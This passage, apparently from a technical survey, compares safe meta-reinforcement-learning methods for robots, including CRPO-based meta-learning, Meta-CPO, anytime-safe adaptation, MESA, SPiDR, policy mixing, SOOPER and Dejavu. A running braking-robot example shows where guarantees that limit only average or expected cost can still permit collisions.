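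θ ← θ + β∇_θ (1/N) Σ J_i(θ_i)

Both loops run during training, usually in a simulator. In the field, the robot runs only the inner loop.

The outer gradient takes a lot of computation because θ_i already contains a gradient. Differentiating that gradient produces the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J_i. For a policy with 10,000 weights, this matrix has 100 million entries.

### Why average safety is not enough

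Suppose the braking robot can brake early or late before each obstacle. Braking late saves time and earns a reward of 1, while braking early earns 0. On a dry floor, neither causes a collision. On a slippery floor, braking late always causes one, at a cost of 1. The budget is 0.2 collisions per stop. Half of the training tasks have a dry floor and half have a slippery one. The policy has a single weight, the probability p of braking late. The best policy within the budget is p = 1 on the dry floor and p = 0.2 on the slippery one.

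As with domain randomisation, the average cost can be safe when the cost on one floor is not. An initial p of 0.3 gives an average cost of 0.15 but a cost of 0.3 on the slippery floor. An initial p of 0.2 is safe on both floors, but the first update may make the policy unsafe. If a reward-only step adds 0.15 to p, the cost on the slippery floor rises to 0.35, while the average rises only to 0.175.

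A constraint on each fully adapted policy doesn't protect the robot during the earlier updates. Suppose the inner loop makes five updates, each moving p by up to 0.12 towards the best value for the floor the robot is on. A robot that starts at 0.2 ends at 0.8 on the dry floor and 0.2 on the slippery one, for an average final reward of 0.5. A robot that starts at 0.8 ends at 1 on the dry floor and 0.2 on the slippery one, for an average of 0.6.

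An outer loop that scores only the final policies therefore selects 0.8 as the starting point. On the slippery floor, the robot would then run policies with costs of 0.8, 0.68, 0.56, 0.44 and 0.32 before returning to 0.2. If it made one stop with each, the expected number of collisions would be 1.8 more than the budget allows.

### Violations averaged over tasks

In *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) treat the tasks as CMDPs that arrive one at a time. Their inner loop is CRPO, an existing algorithm for a single CMDP. If every cost is within budget, a CRPO update improves the reward. Otherwise it reduces one of the costs that are over budget.

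With exact estimates of future reward and cost, and costs of at most 1 per step, the policy that CRPO returns after M updates satisfies

J_c − d ≤ 2D/(αM) + 4α|S||A|/(1 − γ)³

Here α is the learning rate, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal policy and the initial one, averaged over the states the optimal policy visits. With the best choice of α, the number of updates needed for a given accuracy is proportional to D, so adaptation is shorter when the initial policy is closer to the optimal one.

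A better initial policy can greatly reduce the number of updates the bound requires. On a 7 × 7 grid with four actions and γ = 0.9, a random initial policy has a D of at most 1.39, and the bound requires about 35 million updates to guarantee a violation below 0.5. If the initial policy already picks the best action 99% of the time, D is about 0.01 and the bound requires 250,000 updates.

The outer loop learns such an initial policy. After each task, it takes a gradient step that brings the initial policy closer to the one CRPO returned. It gives more weight to states that the returned policy visits often, estimating the visit frequencies from the recorded data. A second learner adjusts α in the same way.

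After T tasks, Khattar and colleagues prove that the average violation is at most of order

(1/√M) × √(1/√T + E/T + D̂²)

E is the total error from using estimated policies and state frequencies in place of the true optimal ones. D̂² is the average divergence that remains with the best single initial policy, so it is small when the tasks are similar. The first term shrinks slowly as tasks are added and is still 0.1 after 100 tasks, which matters as much as a D̂² of 0.1.

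This average adds up each task's signed difference from the budget and divides by T, so being under budget on one task can offset being over it on another. If the budget is 0.2 and the final policy has a cost of 0 on the dry floor and 0.4 on the slippery one, the average violation is 0. The average also leaves out every policy the robot ran before the final one.

The initial policy that minimises the divergence can be unsafe. In the braking example, it is the average of the two best policies, p = 0.6, which uses three times the budget on the slippery floor. Its average divergence is 0.42, only slightly below the 0.44 of a random choice between early and late braking. Starting safely at p = 0.2 would raise the average divergence to 0.80, so the bound would require almost twice as many updates.

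The theory also requires the initial policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state. If that minimum is 1% and each state has one dangerous action, the robot has at least a 63% chance of taking one within 100 steps. That risk may be acceptable under a budget on expected cost, but not under a state-wise constraint.

Khattar and colleagues compared their method with other ways of choosing the initial policy, such as averaging earlier policies or reusing one from another task. On Frozen Lake and on Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing upwards, their method reached high reward and low constraint violation sooner than the alternatives when the tasks had little in common. A policy reused from another Acrobot task earned high reward but failed to meet the constraints. They list zero constraint violation as a goal for future work.

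### Differentiating through a constrained update in Meta-CPO

Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, put the constraint into both loops. Their method, Meta-CPO, uses constrained policy optimisation (CPO) for every update. Each inner step finds the weight change x that solves

maximise gᵀx subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ and b + aᵀx ≤ 0

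The vectors g and a are the reward and cost gradients, and b is the current cost minus the budget. With the matrix H, the first condition limits how far the policy's action probabilities may move. If no x meets both conditions, the step only reduces cost.

The outer update depends on how the solution x changes with the initial weights. Meta-CPO computes this by differentiating the equations that any solution of such a problem must satisfy, a technique called differentiable convex optimisation. The outer update is itself a CPO step that uses the reward and cost of the adapted policies, averaged over tasks.

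In the braking example, the inner steps on the slippery floor bring p back to 0.2 from any start up to 0.8, so raising the initial p slightly does not change the final cost, and this derivative is zero. On the dry floor, a higher initial p gives a higher final p, until the final p reaches 1. The outer gradient therefore favours a higher initial p and has no term for the violations that occur on the slippery floor while p returns to 0.2.

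Averaging the outer constraint over tasks makes this worse. Five updates from p = 1 reduce the cost on the slippery floor only to 0.4. The cost on the dry floor is zero, so the average is 0.2, which meets the budget. The average final reward is 0.7, compared with 0.6 when starting from p = 0.8, so the outer loop would select p = 1 even though the resulting policy ends at twice the budget on the slippery floor.

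Cho and Sun's main theoretical claim is that the meta-policy improves steadily during training. They argue that, with small enough steps, the new meta-policy performs at least as well as the adapted policies on average. This can't be true in general of the meta-policy before it adapts. If one task rewards running forwards and another running backwards, no single policy can match two policies that each suit their own task.

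The implementation also departs from the theory. The solver could handle only small networks, so the policy had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. It couldn't use H efficiently either, so Cho and Sun limited the distance between old and new weights instead. They acknowledge that this can undermine the guarantee. Two weight changes of the same length can alter the policy by very different amounts. For example, if a policy draws its action from a normal distribution, shifting the mean by 0.1 gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.005 when the standard deviation is 1, but 0.5 when it is 0.1.

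The experiments used three simulated navigation tasks, with five inner updates and three random seeds. The test tasks lay at or beyond the edge of the training range. In one, a car had to drive in a circle among hazards. The circle's radius increased from 0.7–1.0 in training to 1.2–1.5 in testing, the number of hazards rose from 3–7 to 7–12, and the cost limit dropped from 10 to 5. Meta-CPO adapted to the lower limit, while CPO, TRPO (an unconstrained algorithm) and a meta-learning version of TRPO were unstable or exceeded it.

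*Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024) reduces computation by using first-order meta-gradients, which ignore how the inner update depends on the initial weights. It also adds a single safety critic for all tasks to the outer loop. The inner loop can use various safe learning algorithms.

### A closed-form step that keeps every policy within budget

In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu (2025) set a stricter goal, which they call anytime safety. Adapting to a new task τ produces a sequence of policies π¹, π², π³ and so on, and anytime safety requires each one to satisfy J_c(π) ≤ d on τ. This is the safe exploration requirement applied to these policies, and it limits only their expected cost.

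With one constraint, the update is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) × exp[(A(s, a) − uA_c(s, a))/η], with η = λ + (1 − γ)uλ_c

The advantage A(s, a) is how much more future reward action a brings than the old policy's average action in state s, and A_c(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. The multiplier u sets how heavily cost counts against reward, λ limits the size of the step, and λ_c is a safety coefficient. All of these apply to the new task. The only unknown is u, which a standard dual method can find quickly.

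This formula solves a problem in which the new policy maximises its average reward advantage, minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy, subject to

J_c(π_old) + (average of A_c)/(1 − γ) + λ_c × KL ≤ d

The first two terms predict the new policy's cost as if it visited the same states as the old one. The last term grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies and accounts for the error from visiting different states. If λ_c is large enough, the true cost can't exceed the left-hand side.

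If the old policy is within budget, at least one solution exists, because leaving the policy unchanged makes the last two terms zero. The new policy is therefore also within budget, so the same guarantee applies to the next update. Xu and Zhu also prove that a step never reduces the reward if λ has a suitable value.

Suppose the braking robot starts at p = 0.1, with λ = 0.5. A single braking decision has no later states, so λ_c can be zero. Late braking has a reward advantage of 1 over early braking. On the dry floor, its cost advantage is 0, so u = 0 and the update raises p to 0.45. On the slippery floor, its cost advantage is 1, so the dual method sets u to about 0.59 and p rises only to 0.2, exactly at the budget.

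### Meta-training for the worst task

The sequence needs a safe first policy, and meta-training has to provide one. Xu and Zhu maximise the average reward after one adaptation step, but they require the initial policy to be safe on *every* task:

J_c(π_φ) ≤ d + δ_c for every task τ

where δ_c is an optional tolerance. In the braking example with δ_c = 0, this rules out any start above 0.2. Ni and Kamgarpour describe how the method finds such a policy. Each gradient step uses the task on which the current policy violates its constraint most. In practice, the search can cover only the tasks it has sampled.

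The closed form also reduces computation in the outer loop. Because it expresses the adapted policy directly, meta-training doesn't need the Hessian. The abstract of *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports training up to 70% faster and testing up to 50% faster than with existing methods. The timing comparison included Meta-CPO, a meta-learner based on CRPO, and MAML with a penalty on cost.

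A theorem describes the trade-off between reward and safety. After one step, the violation on any task is at most CR − ε, where R reflects how far apart the tasks are, ε is a margin that the designer chooses, and

C = 4γαA_c^max/(1 − γ)²

A_c^max is the largest cost advantage and α is a constant from the analysis. The average reward is close to that of the best policies under the tighter budget d − ε, minus a term that grows with the variation among tasks. Setting ε = CR guarantees zero violation, while setting ε = 0 compares the method with the true optimum but allows a violation of up to CR.

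The zero-violation case can be very conservative. At γ = 0.99, the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 39,600. With a budget of 25, the product of the other factors must be less than about 0.0006. Otherwise, the tighter budget is negative and no policy can meet it. The actual policies may still earn good reward in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any level of it.

The theorem also uses a small step size, with λ = 2γαA^max/(1 − γ), where A^max is the largest reward advantage. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, one update can change the odds of one action over another by at most about 1%. Raising the probability of late braking from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies its odds by 16, which would take at least 275 updates. Xu and Zhu's adaptation tests ran for 15 updates, so unless α is small, they probably used larger steps than the theorem allows.

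They tested the method on six simulated tasks, three with walking or running robots and three with collision avoidance. For each adaptation step, they plotted the highest cost on any test task. This is a much better measure than average cost, because the average can stay low even when one task exceeds its budget. The paper reports that the method complied strictly with the constraints.

### What the robot must know to compute the step

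The formula uses the old policy's expected cost on the new task, its reward and cost advantages on that task, and the budget. The safety coefficients depend on the largest possible advantages. All of these except the budget depend on the dynamics.

Ni and Kamgarpour object that the safety guarantee assumes the learner knows the test task. This assumption matters in the braking example because a robot on a slippery floor that used the dry floor's cost advantages would set u to 0 and move in a single step to p = 0.45, more than twice the budget.

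Xu and Zhu describe their method as adapting to unseen tasks, but a task can be absent from training and still be fully known when adaptation begins. The robot can also estimate missing quantities by running the current policy, which is already within budget. However, the theorem's bounds contain no term for estimation error. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 10, the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of 2.2, so a policy with an estimated cost of 25 could plausibly have a true cost of 28 or 29.

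A designer could subtract a margin from the budget to cover this error. In the example, the margin would be about 3.7 for 95% confidence. The cost advantages need a similar margin, which is harder to calculate because the robot has to estimate these advantages for actions it rarely takes.

Ni and Kamgarpour also tested Xu and Zhu's method on their grid world with varying noise. Like the other methods, it stayed within budget on all ten test tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour's own algorithm, which mixes a safe policy with a less conservative one, had about half the regret of the next-best method. Because every method started from the same safe policy, the test supports Xu and Zhu's adaptation step but not their meta-training.

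*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* protects the robot in another way, by masking the policy so that unsafe actions have a very small probability. The method therefore constrains individual actions as well as expected cost. Masking also requires knowing enough about the task to tell which actions are unsafe under the new dynamics.

### How much experience the methods need

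The ISDAC tests left out three methods, those of Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and Xu and Zhu. Li and colleagues could not get satisfactory performance from these methods within their interaction budget, and say that poor sample efficiency may be the reason. They published no results from these attempts, so readers can't judge how far the methods fell short or whether better tuning would have helped.

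These methods probably need a lot of data, because they mostly learn from data the current policy has just collected and discard it after the update. Meta-CPO samples five tasks per outer update and makes five inner updates on each. With ten episodes per inner update, that is at least 250 episodes for one change to the initial weights. By contrast, the context-based methods in Li and colleagues' experiments reuse old data many times.

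Faster computation addresses only part of this criticism. Li and colleagues also mention the computation that inner-loop optimisation requires, which the closed-form step reduces. But a method that needs half the computing time may still need as many episodes, and the number of episodes matters more for a robot in the field. Five updates with ten episodes each would require 50 episodes on the new floor, whereas Rapid Motor Adaptation needs half a second of walking.

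### Meta-learning the safety critic in MESA

The initial weights can also belong to a safety critic. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *MESA*, a method that learns from recorded examples of safe and unsafe behaviour in many environments. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. If c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, its training target for a recorded transition is

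c + (1 − c)γQ(s′, a′)

The inner loop adjusts the critic's weights ψ to the data D_i from one environment, and the outer loop looks for initial weights from which this adjustment works well:

ψ_i = ψ − η∇L(ψ, D_i)

where L is the squared difference between the critic's estimate and its target. When the dynamics change, the critic adapts to a small dataset from the new environment. The robot then learns its task while the critic watches for risky actions, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk is too high.

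The critic trains on recorded data, so meta-training causes no new violations. The recordings can include collisions from a simulator or from earlier failures. For the braking robot, they might contain hard stops at many friction levels. A few stops at friction 0.4 could then correct the critic's estimate for a range of speeds, while a critic trained only at 0.8 would need examples at each speed.

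Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated environments, including some with different pole lengths or disabled joints. MESA reduced violations under unseen dynamics by up to a factor of two while maintaining task performance. It does not guarantee that the policy stays within a budget. The critic also cannot adapt until someone collects data from the new environment, so right after an unexpected fault it still reflects the old dynamics.

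### Which experiments change the dynamics

Many of these experiments vary the goal or the positions of hazards, which is easier to adapt to than a change in friction. If a hazard moves, the robot can usually see its new position. The robot's actions also have the same effects as before, so a policy that brakes in time for one hazard will brake in time for another.

| Method | What differs between tasks | Do the dynamics change? |
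|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | parameters such as rewards and transition probabilities; in Frozen Lake, the positions of the holes | in some tasks |
| Meta-CPO | circle size, wall distance, numbers of buttons and hazards, and in one test the cost limit | no |
| Xu and Zhu, as tested by Ni and Kamgarpour | noise in the robot's movements | yes |
| MESA | pole length, disabled joints | yes |

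All the plotted rewards in Xu and Zhu's Half-Cheetah test are negative, which would fit the common version of the task, where the target speed changes each time but the physics doesn't. The best evidence that their step stays safe under changed dynamics is therefore the 7 × 7 grid, where adaptation started from a policy that was safe at the highest noise level.

### When the dynamics change again

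Anytime safety requires an initial policy that is safe on the new task. The meta-policy meets this condition for every task in its family, but an adapted policy may not. Suppose the braking robot has raised p from 0.2 to 0.9 on a dry floor. If the floor then becomes slippery, the current policy averages 0.9 collisions per stop, and the constraint in the closed-form update may have no solution, because even leaving p unchanged would be far over budget.

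The robot could return to the meta-policy, which is safe on both floors, but it would probably notice the change too late to stop, as in the brake-test example.

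## Starting from a conservative policy and moving away from it

A policy that has adapted to a dry floor may no longer be safe on a slippery one, so it helps to keep a conservative policy, which meets the constraint under all plausible dynamics. The braking robot, for example, meets the constraint at 1.7 m/s for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8, though it could safely drive faster on a dry floor. Several methods start from a conservative policy and give control to a faster one only to the extent that the evidence indicates this is safe.

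The conservative policy usually comes from simulation. Xu and Zhu's training on the worst task is one way to find it. *SPiDR*, by As and colleagues, changes the cost instead. At each simulated step, it passes the same state and action to several simulators with randomly drawn parameters, such as different frictions. It measures the variance v of their predicted next states, summed over the state's dimensions, and trains the policy on the cost

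c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + w v(s, a)

where w is a fixed weight. Any algorithm for constrained problems can do the training.

Suppose the simulated frictions are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8. One 0.02-second step of full braking then reduces the robot's speed by 0.08 to 0.16 m/s, with a variance of about 0.0005. Half braking has a quarter of that variance, and coasting has none. Half braking takes twice as long to stop the robot, but its total penalty is half as large, so the policy learns to brake early and gently.

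As and colleagues prove that the policy is safe on the real robot if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the worst mismatch between simulation and reality. The variance only reflects differences between the simulators, so if they all leave out tyre slip, it misses the resulting error. The proof also assumes that some policy can meet the budget with the penalty included. If none can, the remaining options are a better simulator or safe learning on the real system.

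### Mixing in a faster policy

In a 2026 ICML paper, Ni and Kamgarpour move away from the conservative policy by randomly choosing between it and a less conservative candidate before each episode.

The candidates come from simulation. The training algorithm samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set, chosen so that nearly all of the sampled tasks are within a distance ε of one in the set. For each task in the set, it computes a near-optimal policy, which becomes a candidate. It also computes one conservative policy that keeps the expected cost within budget on every task in the set. For each of these tasks, it stores the predicted reward and margin of both the candidate and the conservative policy, where the margin is how far the expected cost is below the budget.

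On the real robot, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It selects the candidate with the highest predicted reward and sets its weight α to 0.
2. Before each episode, it picks the candidate with probability α and the conservative policy otherwise.
3. It compares the average measured reward and margin with the stored predictions. If the gap is larger than chance and simulation error could explain, it discards the candidate and returns to step 1.
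4. If the predictions have held for long enough, it raises α and starts a new average.

Because each task comes with a prediction for the conservative policy too, the algorithm can sometimes rule out a candidate without ever running it.

The first increase in α has to be safe even if the candidate is as bad as possible. Ni and Kamgarpour scale the constraint signal to lie between −1 and 1, so at γ = 0.9 no policy's margin can be below −10. Ignoring estimation error, their first weight is

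α₁ = v/(v + 2/(1 − γ))

where v is the conservative policy's predicted margin. A margin of 5 gives 5/(5 + 20) = 0.2. By then, the robot has run the conservative policy long enough to know that its true margin is at least half the prediction, or 2.5. In the worst case, the mixture's margin is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 10 = 0, so its expected cost just meets the budget.

Each later increase multiplies the odds α/(1 − α) by 1.5. Before an increase, the algorithm needs

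32 ln(4K/δ)/((1 − γ)²v_α²)

episodes, where K is the planned total, δ is the allowed failure probability and v_α is the mixture's predicted margin. This number rises steeply if the candidate uses its whole budget, as good policies often do. The table continues the example with a million planned episodes and δ = 0.1, and shows some of the steps.

| Weight α on the candidate | Predicted margin of the mixture | Episodes before the next increase |
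|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2,200 |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 3,500 |
| 0.46 | 2.7 | 7,600 |
| 0.74 | 1.3 | 33,000 |
| 0.87 | 0.7 | 123,000 |

Reaching a weight of 0.9 takes about 270,000 episodes in all. That may be acceptable for software that runs many short episodes, but it is far too slow for a robot that has to adapt within an hour.

The guarantee also permits harm, because it limits only the expected cost. Suppose the candidate always brakes late, as in the earlier example with a budget of 0.2 collisions per stop. With the same K and δ, the robot brakes early for the first 14,000 stops, then brakes late in one stop out of eleven. If the floor is slippery, it needs about 4,200 more stops to discard the candidate and collides about 385 times during them. Its average over those stops is 0.09 collisions per stop, so it stays within the budget throughout.

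### The guarantee and the covering number

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy in the test phase is within budget. The regret over K episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, is at most of order

√(CK)/((1 − γ)²ξ) + εK/((1 − γ)³ξ)

Here ξ is the margin by which some single policy satisfies the constraints on all tasks (the simultaneous version of Slater's condition). The covering number C is the smallest number of tasks such that a randomly drawn task lies within ε of one of them with probability at least 1 − δ. The second term grows in proportion to K because the simulated candidates are only near-optimal, and the resulting loss recurs in every episode.

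The theorem's requirements are demanding. The distance ε must be at most ξ/(8L + 18), where L is the factor in the general bound on how far cost can move. At γ = 0.9, L is 190, so a margin ξ of 5 requires the real dynamics to be within about 0.003 of a simulated task's in total variation. The theorem's overall confidence is 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C. For C = 100, a confidence of 90% needs a δ of about 0.0015, and the training phase then begins by sampling 19 million tasks. Even then, the set may miss conditions with a combined probability below δ, which is a problem if the rarest floors are the most dangerous.

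To find a policy within ε of the best reward, where ε now stands for the lost reward, the robot needs a number of samples of order

C/(ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵)

with C measured at the much finer distance ξε(1 − γ)³. Without a training phase, the best comparable guarantee replaces C with |S|²|A|/(1 − γ), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. On a 7 × 7 grid with four actions and γ = 0.9, this is about 96,000. Training in simulation therefore pays off, if we ignore constants and logarithms, when fewer than 96,000 tasks cover the distribution.

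In the noisy gridworld described earlier, about 12,500 noise levels would be enough for a policy whose lost reward is at most 1% of the largest possible value. But that problem has only one hidden parameter. If friction, mass, payload and motor strength each need 100 values, covering every combination takes 100 million tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when parameters are spread evenly over many dimensions. Fewer tasks are needed if most tasks cluster around typical values.

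They also prove that, on some families of tasks, any algorithm needs at least this many samples, up to logarithmic factors, to return a near-optimal policy within budget. This lower bound holds even if the learner can try any action in any state and only the final policy has to be safe. The mixing algorithm matches the bound while also keeping every earlier policy within budget, so safe exploration doesn't increase the order of the number of samples needed on these hardest families. The bound doesn't rule out methods that need far fewer samples on easier families.

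### Results on the grid

The experiment used ten test tasks, with noise levels drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centered at 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5. The comparison included Xu and Zhu's method and two algorithms without a meta-training phase. DOPE+ learns a model of the transitions, and LB-SGD takes gradient steps that keep the policy away from the limit. All the methods stayed within budget, and mixing had about half the regret of the next best method.

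The conservative policy is easy to find in the grid because a policy that is safe at the highest noise level is safe at every lower one. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore computed the best policy for a noise level of 0.5. Robots often have no such worst case. For the robot with a tall load, for example, dry and slippery floors are dangerous in opposite ways.

### Switching back during an episode

The mixing algorithm chooses a policy once per episode and runs it to the end, even if the cost is mounting. SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues propose, decides at every step whether the learning policy may continue. The learning policy's action a goes ahead only if

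cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

where t is the number of steps taken. The estimate Q is a deliberately high prediction of the cost of taking action a and then following the conservative policy. If the sum reaches the budget d, the conservative policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already used 6, with all costs discounted to the start of the episode. If the estimated remaining cost is 5, the total is 11, so the robot falls back on the conservative policy. If the estimate is 3, the total is 9, and the robot keeps using the learning policy.

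This rule allows actions that the conservative policy would never choose, provided that the conservative policy could still finish the episode within budget. If the conservative policy brakes fully whenever the robot is too fast for its clearance, the robot can drive at 2 m/s in open space. With friction known only to be at least 0.4, the robot needs up to 0.51 m to stop, so it must switch to the conservative policy while its clearance is still slightly greater than that.

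### Uncertainty as a cost and as a reward

Computing Q exactly would require a search for the worst dynamics consistent with the data. SOOPER avoids this by training several neural networks to predict the next state and using their disagreement σ as a measure of uncertainty. It evaluates the conservative policy under the average prediction, with the cost of each step raised to

c(s, a) + w‖σ(s, a)‖

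Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough weight w, the resulting estimate is at least as high as the worst-case cost. Their formula makes w very large, about 12,000 for four state dimensions, a noise level of 0.05, costs of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and prediction ranges of twice the disagreement. A disagreement of 0.001 then adds 12 to the cost of every step, so the robot would almost always fall back at once. In practice, w is a setting to tune. On a task in which a cart swings up a pole, larger values kept the cost within budget more reliably, while smaller ones gave higher reward.

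The learning policy trains inside the learned model, where a collision does no harm. Each simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the conservative policy. The last reward is a cautious estimate of what the conservative policy would earn from that point on. If that estimate is 40 and a route that avoids the switch earns 55, the policy learns to take that route. The planning problem has no constraint and needs no Lagrange multiplier, which avoids the multiplier's lag.

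Training also adds a bonus for reaching states where the networks disagree. Uncertainty therefore counts as a cost in the switching rule and as a reward in planning. When the robot visits an uncertain state, the new data reduce the disagreement there. This lowers the cost estimate and lets the learning policy keep control for longer in later episodes. Many earlier methods first explored without regard to reward and only then learned the task.

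SOOPER's combined objective leads to a bound on regret, the reward lost throughout learning. Over N episodes, regret is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much information the data could provide about the dynamics. Regret depends on model uncertainty because the robot needs the conservative policy less often as its predictions improve. The bound guarantees that average regret shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). That is plausible for very smooth dynamics, which do not include a foot striking the ground.

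Both the safety guarantee and the regret bound assume that the dynamics are smooth to a known degree, that noise is Gaussian, and that the model's prediction ranges contain the true dynamics. The conservative policy must be safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and its expected cost from any state must be no higher than the optimal policy's. This second condition is easy to overlook. It applies even in states that the conservative policy never visited in training, and the learning policy may bring the robot into such states.

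### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a navigating robot and a race car. They trained the conservative policies with SPiDR under altered dynamics, then continued learning under the true dynamics. For the race car, the training model left out the forces between tyres and ground that the test model included.

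The safety measure in the SOOPER experiments was the highest average cost at any point in training, so later caution could not offset an early violation. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks, and on each one its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within budget. The other methods were CRPO, SAILR (an earlier algorithm that also switches to a backup policy), and a multiplier method.

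In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car running at 60 control steps per second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. There was a cost for leaving the arena and for hitting a tyre, the latter depending on the car's kinetic energy. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the simulation-trained policy and kept the average cost within budget throughout. In another test, the conservative policy came from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car instead of a simulator, and SOOPER again improved it without exceeding the budget.

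In further simulations, when training episodes did not end at the switch to the fallback, the policy had no signal that its actions would trigger the switch, and it failed to reach the best safe performance on the cart-pole and race-car tasks. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than in training, a simple braking controller also worked as a safe fallback, but the robot learned more slowly than with the conservative policy, so the conservative policy also helped by leading the robot towards useful states.

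SOOPER tolerated some disturbances that were absent when its conservative policies were trained. With actions ranging from −1 to 1, random errors of up to 0.25 in the commands did not push the cost over budget. In all these experiments, the real dynamics stayed fixed while SOOPER learned.

### Certifying a policy before it acts

Mixing and switching both let a new policy act while its safety is still uncertain. Dejavu, the method that Tangri and Calliess propose, first tests each candidate policy on data from the baseline, the policy currently controlling the robot, and lets the candidate take over only after it passes. Dejavu's certificate holds however inaccurate the simulator is, so the method needs no list of plausible dynamics, but it does need a first policy that is safe in the real environment.

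The test estimates the candidate's costs by reweighting the recorded ones. Suppose the baseline brakes late in 10% of stops and the candidate would do so in 20%. A recorded late stop then gets a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2. If half the late stops end in a collision, the baseline has 0.05 collisions per stop and the estimate for the candidate is 0.10. For a longer trajectory, the weight at each step is the product of these ratios up to that step.

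Such products can become very large. If the candidate makes every recorded action just 1% more likely, the weight after 1,000 steps is about 21,000. Dejavu therefore penalises candidates during training for differing from the baseline, and clips the weights at a maximum. The guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds this maximum. If some do, clipping makes the candidate's cost look lower than it is. Tangri and Calliess provide a check for this. The average clipped weight should be 1, and a lower average shows that clipping has reduced some weights.

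The baseline must also sometimes take the actions that the candidate would take. Data from a robot that never exceeds 1.7 m/s cannot be used to certify a policy that drives at 2.4 m/s. Each step away from the baseline in Dejavu is therefore limited to actions that the baseline sometimes takes at random.

The method uses a betting argument to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. A hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. If the cost is at or above the limit, the bets have no expected profit, so the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the candidate passes once the capital reaches 20. The robot can check after every new batch of data, and the chance of wrongly passing the candidate stays at most 5%.

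A fixed error probability for each test would still add up over many tests. Dejavu divides a lifetime error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which sum to 1. When a candidate passes its test, Dejavu carries that test's share over to the next test. This is valid because promoting a safe candidate uses none of the budget, while promoting an unsafe one means the lifetime guarantee has already failed. During a long run of successful promotions, the error level therefore settles at about 65% of the lifetime budget instead of shrinking towards zero. The chance that at least one policy in an unlimited sequence is unsafe is at most the lifetime budget plus the chance that the first policy was unsafe.

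This certainty requires a lot of data. Suppose the limit on expected discounted cost is 25, the candidate's expected cost is 2 units below it, γ is 0.99 and each step costs at most 1. With weights clipped at 10 and an error level of 0.048, the lower bound of Tangri and Calliess implies that promoting the candidate takes at least 2,950 trajectories on average. A poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it tends to produce candidates closer to the limit or over it, which take longer to pass or never do.

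The experiments compared Dejavu with three other methods on a running robot with a speed limit, a navigation task and a small icy grid, with 20 seeds each. The simulators were deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee in all three environments and earned more reward than the two other safe methods, high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) and SPiDR. HCPI also tests candidates on old data, but it hardly improved on its starting policy. SPiDR used no real data, although its penalty needed tuning for each environment. CPO earned the most reward but often ran policies that exceeded the limit. On the two robot tasks, each method that used real data had 10 million steps of it, about 56 hours at 50 steps a second.

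### When no single policy is safe

A conservative policy may not exist even if each floor has its own safe policy. The robot with the tall load, for example, needs half braking at friction 0.8 and full braking at 0.4. A policy that picks between them at random with equal probability fails half the time on each floor, and any other split fails more often on one of them. With a limit of 0.2 failures per run, no policy that acts only on the current position and speed is therefore safe on both floors.

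A policy with memory can still succeed, because the brake test before the ramp lets it choose correctly about 98% of the time. Ni and Kamgarpour define their policies as functions of the current state, as do Wendl and colleagues, so those policies could not use the test unless the state included its result. As and colleagues note that their analysis extends to policies that use past observations. A context encoder can therefore help the conservative policy handle a family of dynamics across which no memoryless policy is safe, but the encoder must get its information from actions that are safe on every floor.

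The guarantees also fail if the dynamics leave the modelled range. At friction 0.3, the braking robot's conservative policy collides at every stop. Mixing doesn't prevent this because it starts with that policy. The measured costs would contradict the predictions for every candidate, but the algorithm starts a new average each time it discards one. With the settings used above, discarding each candidate takes 36 stops, so discarding a set of 100 would take 3,600. Reusing the old measurements would reveal the problem much sooner, but the algorithm would still have no safe policy to return to.

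SOOPER has the same problem when its fallback is unsafe, although it may learn an accurate model of the new floor from the collisions. Dejavu can detect an unsafe starting policy by applying its betting test to that policy's own costs, but it has to run the policy to collect them. In each case, the robot needs some other way to stop safely, such as a separate recovery policy or a person who can cut the power.

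### If the dynamics change again during learning

A second change is most dangerous after the robot has moved far from its conservative policy. Suppose the mixing algorithm has raised the weight on late braking to 0.9 and has since made 10,000 stops on a dry floor. If the floor becomes slippery, the expected number of collisions per stop rises to 0.9, well above the budget of 0.2. Because the algorithm still includes the old stops in its average, it needs about 680 more stops to discard late braking, and the robot has about 610 collisions in that time. Without the old data, 44 stops would be enough.

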